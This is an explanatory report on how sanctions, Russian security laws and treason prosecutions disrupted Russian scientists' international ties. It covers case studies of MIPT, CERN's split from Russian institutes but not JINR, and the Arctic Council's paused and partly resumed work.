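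Experimental physicists have the most trouble. T-invariant's *The Passport Black Mark* describes the case of Nikita Asmedianov, who fled Novosibirsk in September 2022, a few days after Russia announced mobilisation. He took up a doctorate at the Technion in Israel, where he published 14 papers with colleagues. A French start-up that wanted to build a fusion device then offered him a job because he had worked on a similar machine in Novosibirsk. France refused him a visa, calling him a risk to the public, and the consul gave no further explanation. The start-up's founder withdrew the offers made to Asmedianov and another Russian physicist, and dismissed the Russians already working there. Asmedianov has appealed and has job interviews in China, and the other physicist has an offer from the United Arab Emirates.

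This is mostly Asmedianov's own account, and his belief that French security services put pressure on the founder is based on hearsay. The French authorities did have reason to worry, because Asmedianov's doctoral research was on exploding metal wires and foils with electrical pulses, and T-invariant acknowledges that such work has military applications. But a policy meant to keep dual-use skills away from Russia may in this case send them to China.

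T-invariant reports that theorists and programmers find work more easily. They face the problem too. Lyubov Borusyak, an education researcher at Moscow City University, interviewed academics who had left Russia, most of them from the humanities, liberal arts and mathematics. Index on Censorship reports that many named their Russian passport as an obstacle, and that most had taken posts at lower-ranking universities than they could have had in Russia.

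### The Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology

MIPT is one of Russia's leading technical universities, and it has been under sanctions longer than most. It grew out of a proposal that the physicist Pyotr Kapitsa sent to Stalin in 1946, when the Soviet Union needed specialists for its nuclear and space programmes. Meduza's *Military research has isolated one of Russia’s leading technical universities internationally* (2026) recounts that after the Soviet collapse MIPT also trained many students who went on to the world's leading technology companies. Its military work never ended, though. Senior students traditionally work on defence, aviation, space or nuclear research as part of their degree, and the university has regularly signed agreements with defence ministry bodies and large arms companies.

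The United States put MIPT on an export-control list in November 2021, three months before the invasion. The rector, Dmitry Livanov, said the decision had surprised him and that he hoped it would not affect academic collaboration with American universities (TASS, *MIPT hopes to continue cooperation with US institutions*). Orlova reports that the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on MIPT in August 2022, which made it illegal for US citizens to cooperate with the institute. The Pentagon's 2026 list also includes MIPT.

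These measures formally restrict sales, payments, services and grants, but they have also made it harder to publish. A former head of an MIPT laboratory told T-invariant that journals restrict papers that give the address of an institution on an American or European sanctions list. MIPT gets round this with internal rules that let staff who cannot name it give their employer as the "Moscow Center for Advanced Studies", which has no website or public description. By the end of summer 2026, 28 of the 250 researchers who had stayed at MIPT were using the name, according to a T-invariant count summarised in BlackSeaNews' *Четверть ученых попавшего под санкции МФТИ уехала за границу*.

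The count covered the 577 researchers who worked in five of MIPT's schools at the end of 2021. At least 129 of them, or 22%, have emigrated since the invasion, most often to Germany, the United States, Britain and Switzerland. Another 158 moved to other institutions in Russia. Some of those 158 may have wanted an employer whose name would not put off foreign journals, though the count does not include their reasons.

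| | Emigrated | Stayed at MIPT |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 129 | 250 |
| Median number of publications | 57 | 40 |
| Median number of citations | 1,090 | 391 |
| Share with no Scopus-indexed paper in 2024–2026 | 12% | about 40% |

The last row is weaker evidence than it looks that the sanctions hurt those who stayed. The most productive researchers could find jobs abroad most easily, so those who left and those who stayed probably differed before the war. Researchers who do classified work for the arms industry also publish little, regardless of how journals treat their employer.

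MIPT is doing well at home. Livanov, a former science and education minister, is planning a technology park in Dolgoprudny, where the university is based. Since 2022 the university has signed more than 35 agreements with Chinese partners in fields such as AI, quantum technology and materials science. In October 2026 Putin awarded its staff the Order of Honour, officially for their contribution to science and education (Moskva News Agency's *Андрей Фурсенко вручил орден Почета коллективу МФТИ в день 80-летия вуза*). The military research that put MIPT on Western lists also gives the Russian government a reason to support it. MIPT depends on that support, so it has little incentive to stop the research to get off the lists.

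### Treason trials

The best-known prosecutions were of three senior researchers at the Khristianovich Institute of Theoretical and Applied Mechanics in Novosibirsk, which studies hypersonic flight. The security service, the FSB, arrested Anatoly Maslov, Alexander Shiplyuk and Valery Zvegintsev for treason in 2022 and 2023. Prosecutors alleged that Maslov, who was 76 when his trial opened, had passed secrets to China. His colleagues said in a public letter that the three had only given conference talks and taken part in international projects. The trials were closed, so outsiders cannot check the evidence. Courts sentenced Maslov to 14 years in prison in May 2024 and Shiplyuk to 15 years that September.

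Another Novosibirsk physicist, Dmitry Kolker, died in custody in 2022 after the FSB took him from a clinic where he was being treated for cancer. He too was reportedly suspected of leaking secrets to China.

Scientists were prosecuted even when they had followed the rules. Russian institutes have committees that check papers and talks for state secrets before they go abroad. T-invariant's *Research Troops* (2025) reports that in nearly all the treason cases, such a committee had approved the contacts that the FSB later treated as a crime. The FSB has never charged a committee. A scientist therefore cannot know in advance which contacts are safe, and may reasonably decide to have none.

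Orlova counts at least 40 scientists in detention in 2026, 14 of them on treason charges. The FSB has also begun to prosecute researchers for embezzlement, on the theory that poor research is a misuse of public money. More than 9,000 Russian scientists signed an open letter against the invasion in February 2022. Meduza's *Russian academics signed an anti-war letter four years ago* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the FSB was questioning signatories again and universities were refusing to renew some signatories' contracts.

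### "Unfriendly" countries and reports to the FSB

Russia restricted institutional ties almost as quickly as the West did. T-invariant reports that a government directive of 5 March 2022 bars universities and institutes from approving cooperation agreements with partners from 49 "unfriendly" states, or with people who hold those states' passports. The directive came a day after the European Commission published the details of its own suspension. A Moscow institute that wanted to keep its German partner would have needed both governments to reverse their decisions.

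Later measures affected individuals. Russia has declared at least 19 Western universities, alliances and academic programmes "undesirable", among them Stanford, Yale and Berkeley. People affiliated with one, including students, can face up to four years in prison, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Designates Stanford University as Undesirable* (2026).

Reporting duties predate the war and vary from place to place. Russian institutes have security offices, known as First Departments. A biologist in Siberia told T-invariant that staff at his institute had always had to fill in a form after every international conference, listing everyone they had spoken to. The security office also pressed him to inform on his colleagues, but he refused. A physicist in St Petersburg said that nobody had checked publications in practice until the security officers "dropped on our heads" when the war began.

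A June 2025 law made such checks national. Institutions must enter any planned research with foreigners in a state database for FSB review, even if no money changes hands. The law took effect on 1 September 2025. The New Times' *Today, the law on FSB control over science, education, and technologies* (2025) reported that the defence ministry and other security bodies had removed their own projects from its scope, leaving only civilian research covered. *Scientific Activities Involving Foreign Counterparties Will Be Subject to Coordination* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2025) describes the detailed rules, which the government published that November. A separate law on sending human genetic data abroad followed in September 2026. T-invariant's *They Came for the Geneticists?* reports that geneticists fear this law will delay their papers and expose them to prosecution.

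The official justification for the 2025 law was that the FSB should monitor the transfer of research abroad without limiting the "freedom of scientific creativity" (Meduza, *Putin signs law giving FSB oversight of Russia’s scientific collaboration abroad*, 2025). Some scientists privately welcomed the law, hoping that the FSB would find it harder to call a project treason after approving it. But the economist Andrei Yakovlev, of Harvard's Davis Center, expects researchers to avoid foreigners altogether to stay out of trouble.

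The Russian government also removed a reason to seek contact. In March 2022 it suspended the targets that had pushed researchers to publish in journals indexed by Web of Science and Scopus, and the science ministry stopped counting conference participation when it assessed scientists. The Western withdrawal contributed to this, since Russian institutes could hardly keep assessing their staff with databases they were losing. Researchers who had gone abroad mainly to meet a target no longer had a reason to bear the expense.

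### The fall in conference papers

About 35,000 conference papers had at least one Russia-based author in 2021, according to Science|Business. The number fell to about 20,000 in 2022 and was 10,597 for 2023 by mid-November. Even allowing for the missing weeks and for papers that databases add late, the number probably fell by more than half in two years.

The count is an imperfect measure of who went to conferences. About 5,000 of the 15,000 papers lost in 2022 were from one outlet, the *Journal of Physics: Conference Series*, which belongs to Britain's Institute of Physics. Russian papers there fell from nearly 6,000 in 2021 to 1,023 in 2022, and to 106 in roughly the first ten months of 2023. The series also publishes the proceedings of conferences held in Russia, and the institute's publishing company suspended sales in Russia, so some of the missing papers may have come from Russian meetings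 that lost their publisher. Scientists who emigrated also drop out of the count once they change employer, even if they travel more than before.

Andrey Kalinichev, a Russian-born research director at IMT Atlantique in France, used to see a dozen or two Russian participants at conferences in his field. By 2023 he saw one or two, or none.

The FSB database, the Bonn restrictions and the Pentagon's list came too late to explain this, since they all date from 2025 or 2026. Flights, bank cards and the assessment rules changed within weeks of the invasion, and the Novosibirsk arrests began that summer.

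People who know Russian science disagree about which of these factors mattered most. Kalinichev blames the treason trials and the authorities' growing suspicion of foreign contacts. An anonymous scientist in Russia told Science|Business that travel costs and visas were to blame, and that fear of a treason charge was "not an important factor". They may have had different colleagues in mind, since a specialist in hypersonic flight has more to fear from the FSB than a botanist does.

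Science|Business found that Russia's joint publications with China and India kept growing in 2022, while those with the United States, Germany, Britain and Japan fell sharply. Treason cases are unlikely to have been the main deterrent, because the most prominent ones were about China and should have discouraged work with Chinese partners at least as much as with Western ones. The dropped targets cannot explain the split either, because they applied to work with any country. The remaining explanations are the Western restrictions and the Russian government's hostility to "unfriendly" states, and the publication counts don't show how much each contributed.

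The Western barriers probably explain most of the early fall in travel, because they were immediate and affected every Russian scientist, whatever their field. They do not explain why Gudkov's colleagues stopped answering the phone, because a phone call does not require a visa, plane ticket or credit card. Fear of the Russian authorities is the more likely reason.

### The claim that the blockade failed

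In July 2023 Putin told a quantum technology conference in Moscow that other countries' "de facto blockade" of Russian science had not succeeded. Some evidence from critics of the Kremlin supports him. Orlova concludes that the sanctions did not weaken the natural sciences or technology in Russia, because the state gave them priority and China supplied equipment, facilities and access to databases. Moscow State University has signed more than 80 agreements on joint projects with Chinese technology companies since the invasion. Vedomosti's *Как российская наука меняет географию публикаций в международных журналах* (2026) reports that Russian scientific publishing has moved noticeably towards the East and the global South but continues in Western journals.

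Orlova relies largely on agreements signed and students enrolled, which are poor evidence of research quality. Two months later, T-invariant's own count at MIPT found that more than a fifth of the researchers had emigrated, and that those who left were more productive than those who stayed. China was also slow to replace the West at conferences. Russian conference papers with Chinese co-authors reached a record in 2022 but made up only 1.5% of Russia's total.

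As a claim about contact, Putin's statement was wrong when he made it, because Russian participation in conferences was collapsing that year. The loss of contact has been worst in the humanities and social sciences, and China has done little to replace it there. By 2023–24 leading Russian universities had closed or suspended more than 90% of their dual-degree programmes with Western Europe and the United States, mostly in economics, law and international relations. With rare exceptions, Russian sociologists, economists and historians no longer do joint research with Western colleagues, Orlova writes, and the outside world now knows much less about what is happening inside Russia.

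## How CERN ended its agreements with Russia but kept one with Dubna

Particle physicists lost touch with their Russian colleagues more slowly than sociologists or historians did. MIT gave notice to Skoltech the day after the invasion, but CERN took two years and nine months to end its cooperation with Russian institutes. CERN never ended its cooperation with JINR, the intergovernmental laboratory at Dubna.

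Much of the delay came from CERN's contracts. As an observer, Russia could attend meetings of the CERN Council, but it has never been a member state. Its institutes took part in experiments under a 2019 International Cooperation Agreement. CERN (2023) explains that such agreements normally last five years and then renew automatically for another five, unless one side gives written notice at least six months before they expire.

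The Council decides whether to give notice. Each member state has two delegates on it, often civil servants from its science ministry. The resolutions on Russia needed a two-thirds majority of all member states, which at the time meant 16 of 23, so an abstention had the same effect as a vote against.

### From suspension to termination

At an extraordinary session on 8 March 2022, CERN's Council suspended Russia's observer status and ruled out new collaborations with Russian institutions, both "until further notice", according to its resolution (CERN, 2022). It also promised to support physicists in Ukraine, an associate member since 2016. On 25 March it stopped CERN scientists from sitting on scientific committees in Russia and Belarus, and vice versa, and called off joint events. It also stopped granting contracts of association, which give visiting researchers their status at CERN, to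 anyone new from an institute in either country. People who already had these contracts could carry on.

In March the Council had planned to decide in June whether to suspend the agreements themselves. Instead, in a second resolution on 16 June, it declared that it intended to terminate the Russian agreement when it expired, but that it could still decide otherwise if the situation in Ukraine changed (CERN, 2022). Fabiola Gianotti, then CERN's director-general, said this left "the door ajar" for future collaboration, according to Research Professional News' *Cooperation agreements will not be renewed after 2024 expiry*. Waiting for the agreement to expire also gave the experiments more than two years to replace Russian staff and equipment.

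The Geneva Observer's *The Inside Story of How CERN Sanctioned Russia* (2024) reconstructs the final decision from interviews with more than a dozen people, most of them anonymous. In August 2023 CERN's management sent the member states a confidential fact sheet. In it, management classed 55 of the Russian and Belarusian scientists as "mission critical" for running the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) and counted about 100 cases as potential "security problems", a term the newspaper's sources would not explain. The Council postponed the decision in October and took it on 15 December, twelve days before the deadline for giving Belarus notice.

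In a secret ballot, 17 states voted to end the agreements, one more than the two-thirds rule required. Hungary, Israel, Italy, Serbia, Slovakia and Switzerland abstained. The Geneva Observer calls the majority overwhelming, but if two more states had abstained, Russia would have stayed in CERN's programme, in principle until late 2029.

The agreement with Belarus ended on 27 June 2024 and the one with Russia on 30 November 2024. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Fourteenth Session of the Council* (2023) records that the Council also terminated every memorandum under which Russian and Belarusian institutes took part in individual experiments. Russians who worked for institutes in other countries could stay.

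Governments, rather than physicists, made this decision. John Ellis, who worked at CERN for 38 years, told the Geneva Observer that Britain's position came from the very top of the government and that most scientists would have preferred a different outcome. His claim about scientists is harder to check. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) found mixed opinions among CERN researchers, and supporters of the break tended to think it was the obvious choice because Russian institutes had publicly backed the war.

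### The Yugoslav precedent

CERN had excluded a country only once before. In May 1992, during the war in Bosnia, UN Security Council resolution 757 imposed an embargo on the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro. The embargo covered scientific cooperation and visits "involving persons or groups officially sponsored by or representing" the republic. CERN (1993) said in a press release that the resolution was not addressed to it directly, but that it had decided to comply as soon as the embargo was announced. Like CERN's decision on Russia thirty years later, the resolution applied to official ties, not to people of a particular nationality.

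The Science4Peace Forum, a group of scientists who oppose science sanctions, considers the two cases very different. In *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities*, Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues (2025) argue that CERN was implementing a mandatory Security Council decision in the 1990s, whereas no UN body had required it to exclude Russia. The CERN Council did cite a March 2022 General Assembly resolution that deplored the invasion, and all 23 CERN member states had voted for it, but General Assembly resolutions are not binding.

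The critics are right about the law, but Russia, as a permanent member of the Security Council, can veto any mandate from it. A rule requiring one would protect Russia and the other four permanent members from exclusion whatever they did. The critics have a better argument about consistency, since CERN took no comparable step when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan or after the war in Iraq.

### How many scientists were affected

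Published headcounts range from just over 400 to about 1,200. The table compares the figures the Geneva Observer obtained with those from Courthouse News, Physics Today, Swissinfo's *CERN has not completely cut ties with Russia* and an AFP story that The Moscow Times ran as *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted When Europe Lab CERN Cuts Russia Ties* (2024).

| Date | Number | Group counted | Source |
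|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | about 1,200 (nearly 7% of some 18,000) | Researchers linked to Russian institutions | Courthouse News |
| Before the invasion | about 1,000 | Scientists from institutes in Russia, including several hundred from JINR | Physics Today |
| August 2023 | about 850 | Russian and Belarusian scientists | The Geneva Observer |
| December 2023 | about 500 | Russian and Belarusian scientists | The Geneva Observer |
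| Mid-2024 | over 400 | Researchers affected by the end of the two agreements | Swissinfo |
| September 2024 | some 500 | Scientists linked to Russian institutes | The Moscow Times |

The two highest figures probably reflect different definitions of a CERN researcher. The Geneva Observer puts the total at about 12,000 scientists, so the 18,000 must include other groups.

Fewer than half of the Russian scientists left between 2022 and 2024, although the table seems to show that half did. The pre-war figure of 1,000 includes JINR, whose staff kept their access. If JINR accounted for about 300 of them, Russia's own institutes had some 700 people at CERN before the war and 400 to 500 near the end. Scientists who found an employer outside Russia also dropped out of the count, even if they kept working at CERN. It is not clear whether the Geneva Observer's figures include JINR, or whether they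 count people by nationality or by employer.

Only about a third of the 500 lived permanently in the Geneva area. Most of the others presumably worked from Russia and visited, so they lost access to the experiments but did not have to move. Those who lived near CERN would lose their visas along with their CERN status, and some of them had signed statements against the Russian government and were afraid to go back. CERN staff and colleagues in the experiments helped the local group look for jobs, giving priority to those who were afraid to return and to people the accelerator could not easily run without. By the end of 2024, about 90 had found posts at European or American institutes and could stay at CERN, while a much smaller number were still looking.

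After 30 November 2024, people employed by Russian institutes could no longer be CERN users or visit the site, according to *CERN Status and News* (Mnich, 2024), a presentation by CERN's research director. CERN treated them much like anyone else who leaves an experiment, so they would usually be named as authors on papers for one more year. Selected students and their supervisors could keep a computer account for a year so that the students could finish their theses. About 100 doctoral students had to leave. A Russian physicist quoted in *Concerning CERN*, Meduza's translation of a T-invariant article, expected colleagues with long experience at CERN to find work in Europe, but saw no prospects in Russia for young people in the field.

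### Money, equipment and know-how

Russian institutes had been due to pay 2.3 million Swiss francs a year towards running and maintaining the experiments. They had also promised in-kind contributions worth 50 million francs over several years towards upgrading the accelerator and detectors. CERN and its partners now have to cover both. The collaborations that run the experiments drew up their 2025 budgets without Russia and Belarus, and prepared a second version without JINR in case the Council ended that agreement too.

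The 2.3 million francs may not be what CERN lost in 2024. CERN's management suspended all exchanges of money, materials and staff with Russia in March 2022. But shortly before the December 2023 vote, the Russian mission in Geneva told the Geneva Observer that Russian groups were still meeting all their obligations. None of the sources gives the amounts Russia paid between those dates.

Losing people who knew how the equipment worked was potentially more serious. Scientists from Russian institutes had helped to design, build and run ATLAS, one of the two largest LHC detectors, and to analyse its data. Stéphane Willocq, then about to become the experiment's spokesperson, told Physics Today that ATLAS had been passing their tasks and knowledge to other member institutes. Teams at the other experiments and at the accelerator did the same. Joachim Mnich, the research director, thought the handovers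 had worked in most cases, but said, "There may be exceptions where science will suffer."

Mnich had an interest in reassuring people, but later evidence supports him on data-taking. The Council congratulated staff on the "excellent performance" of the 2026 run, according to CERN's *Two Hundred and Twenty-Eighth Session of the Council* (2026). The upgrades were more vulnerable to Russia's departure because they were supposed to receive the 50 million francs' worth of Russian equipment. By July 2024, delays had used up the spare time on some of the most critical parts. In *Report from CERN*, Mnich (2024) attributed this to technical problems, such as those with silicon sensors for ATLAS and a readout chip for its sister experiment CMS. Russia's departure may have added to the delays, but Mnich did not name it as a cause.

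### Russian institutes on author lists

The experiments had trouble publishing with Russian groups long before any of those groups left. Some physicists refused to co-author papers with researchers at Russian institutes, and some of their employers would not allow it. The European Synchrotron Radiation Facility in France, for instance, banned such joint papers, according to Research Professional News' *A physics experiment in Japan is allowing Russian co-authorship by removing all institutional affiliations*.

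The Belle II experiment's solution was to leave every author's employer off the paper, but this met with objections too. Poland's science ministry said it broke the country's funding rules. Research Professional News' *Poland's science ministry says collaboration policy of Belle II experiment violates funding rules* reported that the ministry's position threw the search for a common policy into disarray and would probably worsen delays at CERN too.

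In February 2023 the four large LHC collaborations voted on three options for listing authors from Russian and Belarusian institutes. Parsamyan and Tessarotto (2023) explained the winning option in *Author list in publications*, written for COMPASS, a smaller CERN experiment that was considering whether to adopt it. Under this option, these authors sign with their names and ORCID numbers, and the paper replaces the name of their employer with "Affiliated with an institute covered by a cooperation agreement with CERN". JINR's authors get a similar line that refers to an international laboratory. The journal receives the full list of employers, but readers do not see it. The papers do not thank JINR or the Russian and Belarusian funding agencies, though any of them can ask the experiment for a certificate of what it contributed.

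The compromise allowed the collaborations to start publishing again, and Polish authors and others with funders to satisfy could still name their own institutes. Anyone in the field would still know which countries the phrase referred to. Opponents of the sanctions called the compromise discriminatory, because Belle II had treated all its members alike.

The Council had also declared by then that it intended to end the Russian agreement in 2024, after which the wording would be true only of JINR.

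### The vote on Dubna

JINR had its own agreement with CERN, signed in 2010 and due to expire on 27 January 2025. In March 2022 the CERN Council imposed nearly the same restrictions on JINR as on Russia, but in June it promised only to review the JINR agreement before it expired. In its June resolution, CERN (2022) described JINR as an intergovernmental organisation and a long-standing partner, but acknowledged that JINR had close ties to the Russian government and got most of its money from Russia.

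The review came to a vote in 2024. CERN's *Two-Hundred-and-Seventeenth Session of the Council* (2024) records that the Council "decided not to terminate" the agreement, though most member states seem to have wanted to. T-invariant's sources say that 13 of the 23 voted to terminate it in June, three short of the two-thirds needed. They add that an attempt in March had also failed, and that Germany's abstention decided that vote.

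CERN does not publish its votes, so these figures come from anonymous sources. Swissinfo independently reported that the June vote fell short of two-thirds and that many states abstained. It found only one state, Hungary, that had clearly opposed ending the agreement. Hungary's delegate, László Lengyel, said the decision was not political and simply continued a research collaboration that worked well.

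If the reports of both votes are accurate, at least four governments that had voted to end the agreement with Russia did not vote to end the one with JINR. JINR's legal status gave them a reason to treat the two differently. CERN's spokesman, Arnaud Marsollier, defended the exception by saying that JINR is an international body much like CERN.

Several CERN members also have formal ties to JINR. Hryn'ova (2026), in *Scientific Research as a Weapon in Russia's Hybrid War in Europe*, lists Bulgaria and Romania among JINR's active member states and Germany, Hungary, Italy and Serbia as associates. Three of those associates abstained when CERN voted on Russia in December 2023. These ties may have made some governments reluctant to cut JINR off, but the reported votes are too incomplete to show whether they did.

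The voting rule mattered more than any of these arguments. The agreement would have ended in January 2025 if renewing it had required a two-thirds majority.

### What JINR may still do

JINR and its staff can stay in experiments they had already joined. But the March 2022 restrictions still apply, so JINR cannot join new projects, and scientists from JINR and CERN do not sit on each other's committees or organise events together. Each organisation's observer status at the other is still suspended. CERN also accepts no new people from JINR, so the JINR group will shrink as members retire or change jobs. Sasha Glazov, a particle physicist at DESY who comes from Dubna, told Physics Today that this is hardest on students. A joint CERN–JINR summer school inspired Glazov as a student, and young physicists without such opportunities may turn to China or to military work.

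Russian physicists had hoped to return to CERN through an affiliation with JINR while keeping their jobs at Russian institutes. Mikhail Kovalchuk, who heads the Kurchatov Institute, a large state nuclear research centre, forbade this. Several scientists told T-invariant that the ban covers the Kurchatov Institute and its affiliated institutes and universities, most of which employ specialists in CERN-related work. Kovalchuk had called the physicists' return from CERN a "gift" to Russia.

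CERN stopped admitting new people from institutes in Russia in March 2022, about two years before the Kurchatov ban. Even without the ban, a physicist who joined JINR in 2024 could not have got a CERN pass through it. One ATLAS group leader therefore overstates Kovalchuk's role in blaming him for leaving the JINR agreement "effectively neutered".

Marsollier called what was left of the relationship symbolic, but it was more substantial than that. According to Hryn'ova, 244 people from JINR, including family members, still had access to CERN's sites in November 2025, and another 80 could use its computing systems.

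### The case against JINR

Hryn'ova, a Ukrainian physicist who works on ATLAS for the French research agency CNRS, has campaigned for CERN to drop JINR. Her first argument is that Russia controls it. Russia supplied more than 80% of JINR's budget of almost $200 million in 2023; an earlier figure she gave Physics Today was nearly 80%. Russian citizens make up 93% of the staff. In seventy years JINR has had only one director from another country, a Hungarian who served from 1989 to 1991. Judging by these figures, JINR resembles CERN mostly in legal form, because no state has comparable control over CERN.

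Hryn'ova also objects to JINR's partners. She compared JINR's research plan for 2026 with sanctions databases and found that at least 80 of its 212 Russian partner institutions were under sanctions. Ukraine had listed 71 of them, but the United States had listed only 35, the European Union 20 and Britain seven. Most CERN member states belong to the EU, whose list covers fewer than one in ten of the Russian partners.

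Her third argument is that JINR's connections to arms firms could allow technology from CERN to end up in weapons. One of those firms, Raduga, is also based in Dubna and designed cruise missiles that Russia has fired at Ukrainian cities. JINR helped set up a local university that trains engineers for Raduga and other arms firms. Its 2016 research plan listed Raduga as a participant in its computing project, and in 2014 it reported testing detector electronics on Raduga's equipment with a military representative observing. The last two examples, both about a decade old, show that the institutions worked closely together, but Hryn'ova does not trace any particular technology from CERN through JINR to a weapon.

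JINR's work in occupied Ukraine is better documented and more recent. JINR held an event for young scientists at its resort in Crimea in June 2025, and its 2026 plan includes an institute in Donetsk that Russian authorities created and gave the name of a Ukrainian institute. This objection does not depend on whether particle physics has military uses.

Before the June 2024 vote, Ukraine's delegate to the Council, Borys Grynyov, who had represented his country at JINR for more than twenty years, warned in an article in The Times that JINR was a "backdoor" for Russian spies. Eight days later, Putin visited Dubna with Dmitry Medvedev, by then deputy chair of Russia's Security Council, and praised the joint work of science and industry there as vital to national security. Surprisingly, JINR kept its agreement with CERN a week later.

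Marsollier replied only in general terms, saying that CERN does purely peaceful research, including with its international partners. CERN publishes its results, so the secrecy that Grynyov's warning implied is hard to find there. But Marsollier did not address the skills that JINR's engineers acquire at CERN, which Hryn'ova considers the main danger. Hannes Jung, a retired DESY physicist who helped found the Science4Peace Forum, values the agreement as a channel that both sides can build on later. Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting American scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successor states, thinks JINR should be boycotted if its scientists discuss the war effort with Putin, but expects relations to resume after the war anyway.

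### The position in 2025 and 2026

The agreement renewed in January 2025 and runs until January 2030. JINR reported that its scientific council had welcomed CERN's decision at a meeting in September 2024, where it also welcomed an agreement with China's science ministry to begin eight joint projects.

Governments have since put more pressure on JINR. Ukraine imposed sanctions on it in August 2025. The EU's nineteenth sanctions package, adopted later that year, banned European businesses from signing new contracts with any entity in Dubna's special economic zone, which hosts more than 170 companies. Hryn'ova points out that the ban does not stop JINR scientists who work on projects in the zone from also working on projects in the EU.

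Neither measure has changed CERN's policy. The decisions listed for the Council's June 2026 session do not mention Russia or JINR, and CERN's website still describes JINR's observer status as suspended. The Council would have to give notice by July 2029 to stop the agreement from renewing again. Estonia and Slovenia have become full members since the 2024 vote, so a two-thirds majority now requires 17 of the 25 member states. In 2024, apparently 13 voted for termination.

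## How the Arctic Council paused and partly resumed its work

Russia is one of the eight states that founded the Arctic Council, so the other members had no contract with it that they could end by giving notice, as CERN could. Russia also held the chair when the invasion began. The other seven states stopped taking part on 3 March 2022. Over the next two years they resumed the scientific work in stages, first without Russian experts and then with them. Ministers and senior officials of the eight states have not met in the Council since the pause.

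### Who decides and who does the work

The Ottawa Declaration of September 1996, which is not a treaty, created the Arctic Council. The Council deals with sustainable development and environmental protection, and the declaration excludes military security from its work. Its eight member states make every decision by consensus. Balton and Haig (2026) point out in *Revitalizing the Arctic Council* that the Council therefore cannot formally expel Russia without Russia's consent.

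Six Indigenous organisations, called Permanent Participants, take part alongside the states. According to the Belfer Center's *The Future of Arctic Council Innovation*, they represent about 500,000 of the Arctic's 4 million inhabitants. The states must consult them fully, and many decisions go ahead only with their support.

Before 2022 the Council worked at three levels. Ministers met every two years, when the chair passed to the next country. Senior Arctic Officials, who represent the governments between those meetings, met two or three times a year to approve and supervise projects. Six working groups of experts carried out most of the projects, such as monitoring pollution, cleaning up contaminated sites and preparing for oil spills. The Council's 2004 climate assessment first drew wide attention to how quickly the region was warming.

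The Council had also kept working when relations were bad. David Balton, who used to lead the American delegation, notes that the United States and Russia jointly led the talks on all three binding agreements that the Arctic states negotiated there, "at a time when the United States and Russia had problems with each other" (Ophaug (2026), in *Can the Arctic Council bring East and West together again?*). But only the agreement on scientific cooperation came after the annexation of Crimea; those on search and rescue (2011) and oil pollution (2013) came earlier, when the problems were much smaller.

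### The pause and the first restart, March to June 2022

When the seven states announced their pause, they said they would look for ways to continue the Council's work in the new circumstances. Nikolay Korchunov, the Russian diplomat who chaired the senior officials, criticised the decision and said Russia would continue its chairmanship and concentrate on domestic issues.

Three months later, the seven states said they would resume projects in which Russia did not take part. Iceland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs published their statement of 8 June as *Joint statement on the limited resumption of Arctic Council cooperation* (2022). Because all eight states had approved those projects at a ministerial meeting in Reykjavik in May 2021, the seven did not need a new decision, which Russia could have blocked.

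Balton and Haig report that about 60% of the Council's projects could continue on these terms. The figure comes from an op-ed by an American official and is the share of projects allowed to continue, whether or not they made progress. Experts found it hard to work on circumpolar projects without Russia, the largest country in the region.

The arrangement was also legally awkward. ArcticToday's *Arctic Council nations to resume limited cooperation — without Russia* quotes US State Department guidance that Russia was not being removed from the Council, but that the other seven members would stay away from its meetings and those of its subsidiary bodies. Evan Bloom, of the Wilson Center's Polar Institute, saw two difficulties. Russia, as a member, was entitled to join any project, and senior officials from all eight states normally had to approve a project's results before their release, which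 would be hard to do if seven of them refused to attend meetings.

James Stotts, who led the Inuit Circumpolar Council's delegation, complained to ArcticToday that the states had not involved the Permanent Participants in the decisions to pause work in March and restart it in June, and had only notified them afterwards. He did not say that Indigenous groups would have chosen differently, and his own organisation disagreed about whether to reopen the Council at all. But the states had made Indigenous participation one of the Council's distinguishing features, and they left it out of two of the most important decisions in the Council's history.

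### Written decisions and video calls, 2023–2024

Norway took over the chair from Russia in May 2023, after discreet talks between the two governments. Norway had worked with Moscow on practical matters throughout the Cold War, and Balton and Haig credit that experience with keeping the Council going.

In late summer, all eight states agreed on guidelines that let the working groups make decisions in writing, so Russian experts could contribute again without anyone having to meet with them. In practice, the Norwegian chair had to approach each state, Permanent Participant and working group separately.

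The states consulted the Permanent Participants this time, but under the new procedure the Participants' very few permanent staff had to read large quantities of documents, work out which decisions were being proposed and reply at short notice, with little chance for discussion. According to the Belfer Center report, which draws on a workshop with Indigenous representatives and officials, this placed a heavy burden on their staff and finances.

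In February 2024 the Council announced that the working groups would meet again by video over the next three to four months, with experts from all eight states. This would let Russian and Western experts in the groups talk to each other directly for the first time in two years. Radio Canada International's *Arctic Council resumes working group meetings, held virtually* reports that the agreement followed months of consultation. Morten Høglund, the Norwegian chair of the senior officials, said that "without functioning Working Groups, we don't have an Arctic Council". Sara Olsvig, international chair of the Inuit Circumpolar Council, welcomed the decision.

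The pandemic had made this step easier. The Council had begun meeting online in 2020, so video calls were an established practice and not a new concession to Russia.

### The Council under Denmark, 2025–2026

The Kingdom of Denmark took over the chair in May 2025, and Greenland's foreign minister, Múte Bourup Egede, now holds it (Ophaug (2026), in *Greenland reflects on 30 years shaping Arctic cooperation*). At the handover, the Council approved work plans for 2025–2027 with 41 projects, including the first new ones since the invasion. Until then, the working groups could only continue projects started before the pause, because new ones needed approval from senior officials, who were no longer meeting.

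The United States, like Russia, now makes consensus difficult. At the same handover, the Trump administration objected to any direct mention of climate change in the closing statement, and President Trump was also saying that the United States should acquire Greenland.

Balton and Haig describe progress on the projects as uneven and often slow. A video meeting that spans the Arctic can last only a few hours before it is night for some participants, and connections from remote communities often fail. Observers, such as non-Arctic states and scientific bodies, used to offer ideas and support on the margins of meetings but now have little chance to. The working groups also get less direction because senior officials cannot meet as a body to supervise them.

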